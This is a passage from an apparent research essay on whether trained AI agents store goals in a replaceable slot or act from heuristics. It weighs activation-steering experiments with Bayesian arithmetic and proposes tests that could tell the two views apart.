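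Researchers can also compare an edit with copying the network's entire state at the same place, which involves no search. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that copying a trained direction often has a larger effect than copying the whole state that contains it. When a small model judged a film review, copying one trained direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have moved the answer the opposite way, by about twice as much as the whole state moved it.

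Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the whole state's effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. They tested copying rather than adding a fixed vector, but the same question arises for steering, where a vector's unusually strong effect may reflect the search that found it more than how the network normally works.

### The charge that slots are unfalsifiable

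A reductionist can object that defenders of goal slots can explain away any steering failure. They can blame the training examples, the layer, the coefficient, the judge, a nonlinear code or the model's tendency to return to its task. Any of these explanations may be right in a particular case, but if defenders accept one for every failure, no steering result can refute their view.

If a network instead runs on heuristics, there is reason to expect this pattern, because different contexts activate different heuristics. The reductionist can add that a goal slot is of little practical use if no available tool can edit it.

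A realist can answer that most of the excuses are testable. If the vector is at fault, a better one should work on the same network, and some repairs have removed most of the damage without weakening the effect. The heuristic view is also flexible, because its defenders can explain smooth steering as easily as unreliable steering by supposing that the vector happened to strengthen every relevant habit, as in the example of corridors and rooms. An agent with a single goal should also act differently near a cliff, so context-dependence isn't unique to heuristics.

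The realist can also explain some loss of capability. A chess engine such as Stockfish searches for moves that lead to a win, and nobody doubts that this goal is a real cause of what it does. If someone changed the goal to finishing the game with as many pawns as possible, the engine could still generate legal moves and search through them. But its rules for judging positions quickly are tuned to predict who will win, and its tables of solved endgames record wins, draws and losses. Neither helps much with keeping pawns, so the engine would play the new game much worse than it plays chess.

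A reader of Wentworth's proposal used the chess engine to argue that a retargeted AI might not be able to compete with one that still had its specialised rules. Wentworth replied to similar objections that a general search can produce new rules for itself by dropping some of a problem's constraints, as with the rule about straight-line distance. Whoever is right about the size of the loss, the example shows that a system can lose skill when its goal changes, even if the goal was real and stored separately.

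This defence covers only skills tuned to the old goal. Finding legal moves is useful for any goal in chess, so a retargeted engine should do it as well as before. A model steered towards power-seeking should likewise still work out the price of a pizza in a maths problem. When steering damages such general skills, the realist needs another explanation, such as the diverted attention that Luo and colleagues repaired.

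### How far messy results should move opinion

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh these arguments. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a slot and a collection of heuristics are equally likely. Suppose also that messy steering results have a probability of 0.90 if there is a slot and 0.95 if there is not. These numbers are illustrations, not measurements. The first is high because an imperfect vector produces messy results in either kind of network. After seeing such results,

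P(no slot) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The probability of the heuristic view rises from 50% to about 51%, because the results are only slightly more likely under it than under the view that networks store goals separately.

Twenty independent results of this kind would raise the probability to about 75%, but the published results are far from independent. Many of them use a difference of means on similar models and traits, so a flaw in that method would affect all of those results.

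The same calculation shows how to answer the charge of unfalsifiability. A failure to replace the goal is weak evidence against a slot because a defender of slots expects failure 90% of the time. If researchers first showed that their method works in a network whose goal is known to be replaceable, the defender should expect fewer failures elsewhere. If the probability of failure with a slot fell to 20%, a failure would raise the probability of heuristics from 50% to 83%.

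### Tests that could separate the views

To run this positive control, researchers could train an agent that receives its goal as an input. For example, the input could be a code for one of ten objects, and the agent would learn to fetch that object. Changing the code replaces the goal, so the resulting behaviour is the benchmark for steering. The researchers would build a steering vector in the usual way, add it without changing the code, and compare the agent's behaviour with that benchmark.

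If steering is as unreliable in a network with a goal slot as in other models, the steering method is probably at fault. If it works there but fails in agents that acquired their goals through ordinary training, those agents are less likely to have a slot. Even a network that receives its goal separately can mix it with other information in later layers, so the researchers should test several layers, starting close to the input.

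Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, report a steering failure that is hard to interpret without such a control. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal square on a text map. They tried to change its next move by editing activations at up to the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. A steering vector produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random vector of the same length. When they instead replaced the entire state of those tokens with the state from another decision, the agent made that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Since even this mostly failed, the edited tokens may carry only part of what determines the move.

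Changing the text of the reasoning worked much better. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched its choice in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. The model may depend mainly on written reasoning that it can reread. If so, rewriting the text could redirect it, while editing a few tokens' activations would leave most of the relevant information in place.

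Random vectors of the same length as the goal vector are a weak comparison, because Mack and Turner found that random vectors as long as their learned ones usually did no more than rephrase the model's answer. A fairer test would scale each random vector until it damaged general performance as much as the goal vector did, much as Raj did for traits. If only the goal vector then redirects the agent, general damage can't explain the redirection.

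A vector that strengthened the right habits could also pass this test, so passing it would not show that the network has a goal slot. Improving the vector would provide a clearer test. If there is a slot, better vectors should do less and less damage for a given change of goal, until they do no more than instructing the agent to pursue that goal would. If the goal and the skills depend on the same mechanisms, the damage should level off before it gets that low.

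Researchers could also measure the coefficient needed to bring each input to even odds. In the toy network, the exact vector does this for every map at a coefficient of −b, so the starting log-odds fully predict the coefficient. With the imperfect vector, the first map needs a coefficient of 2.5, and no positive coefficient works on the cliff route. If a network has a slot of this simple kind, the starting log-odds should explain more of the variation in the coefficient between inputs as the vectors improve.

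If the network relies on heuristics instead of a goal slot, no vector should work in some contexts, because the agent relies there on a habit that the vector doesn't affect. Braun found that different vectors failed on different questions, which fits a fault in the vectors better, but that finding concerns traits, not goals. Choosing a coefficient for each input can also easily produce good results by luck, so researchers should choose it using one version of a situation and test it on another.

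The hardest result for heuristics to explain would be competent pursuit of the new goal in unfamiliar tasks. If someone edits an agent with a slot to seek B and then locks the usual door, it should find another way in, even if it has never had to do so for B before. It should manage this about as well as an agent instructed to fetch B, apart from any shortcuts tuned to the old goal. An agent made of habits should succeed only where training happened to give it habits that lead to B. Suppose, again for illustration, that the probability of success is 0.50 with a slot and 0.05 without one. A success would raise the probability of a slot from 50% to 91%, and a failure would lower it to 34%.

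Bush and colleagues have run part of this test on their Sokoban network. When they edited it to take a route they had chosen, it usually finished the level that way. In their examples, the network's plan followed the new route four steps after the edit began. The edit had therefore changed the moves the network planned to make later as well as its next move, as it should if it works through the network's normal planning. But the network's purpose was still to get the boxes onto the targets. In the maze network, where the edit moved the apparent position of the cheese, the agent was only partly reliable in pursuing the new target.

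With a language-model agent, researchers also need a way to tell what the steered agent is pursuing. Arghal and colleagues compare an agent's behaviour across altered environments and tasks with several goals. Okcu and colleagues infer how much the agent values each state from the moves it makes. When the researchers used activations from the end of the model's reasoning, the inferred values predicted 45.2% of moves in new cases, with four possible moves to choose from. A method this inaccurate could miss a real change of goal.

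Okcu and colleagues estimate the agent's beliefs separately from its values. This would also help in a steering experiment, because a steered agent that walks into a wall may have the intended goal but a false belief about where it is. Sometimes neither the goal nor the belief explains the mistake. In three cases, the unedited model chose a direction that it correctly reported was blocked by a wall.
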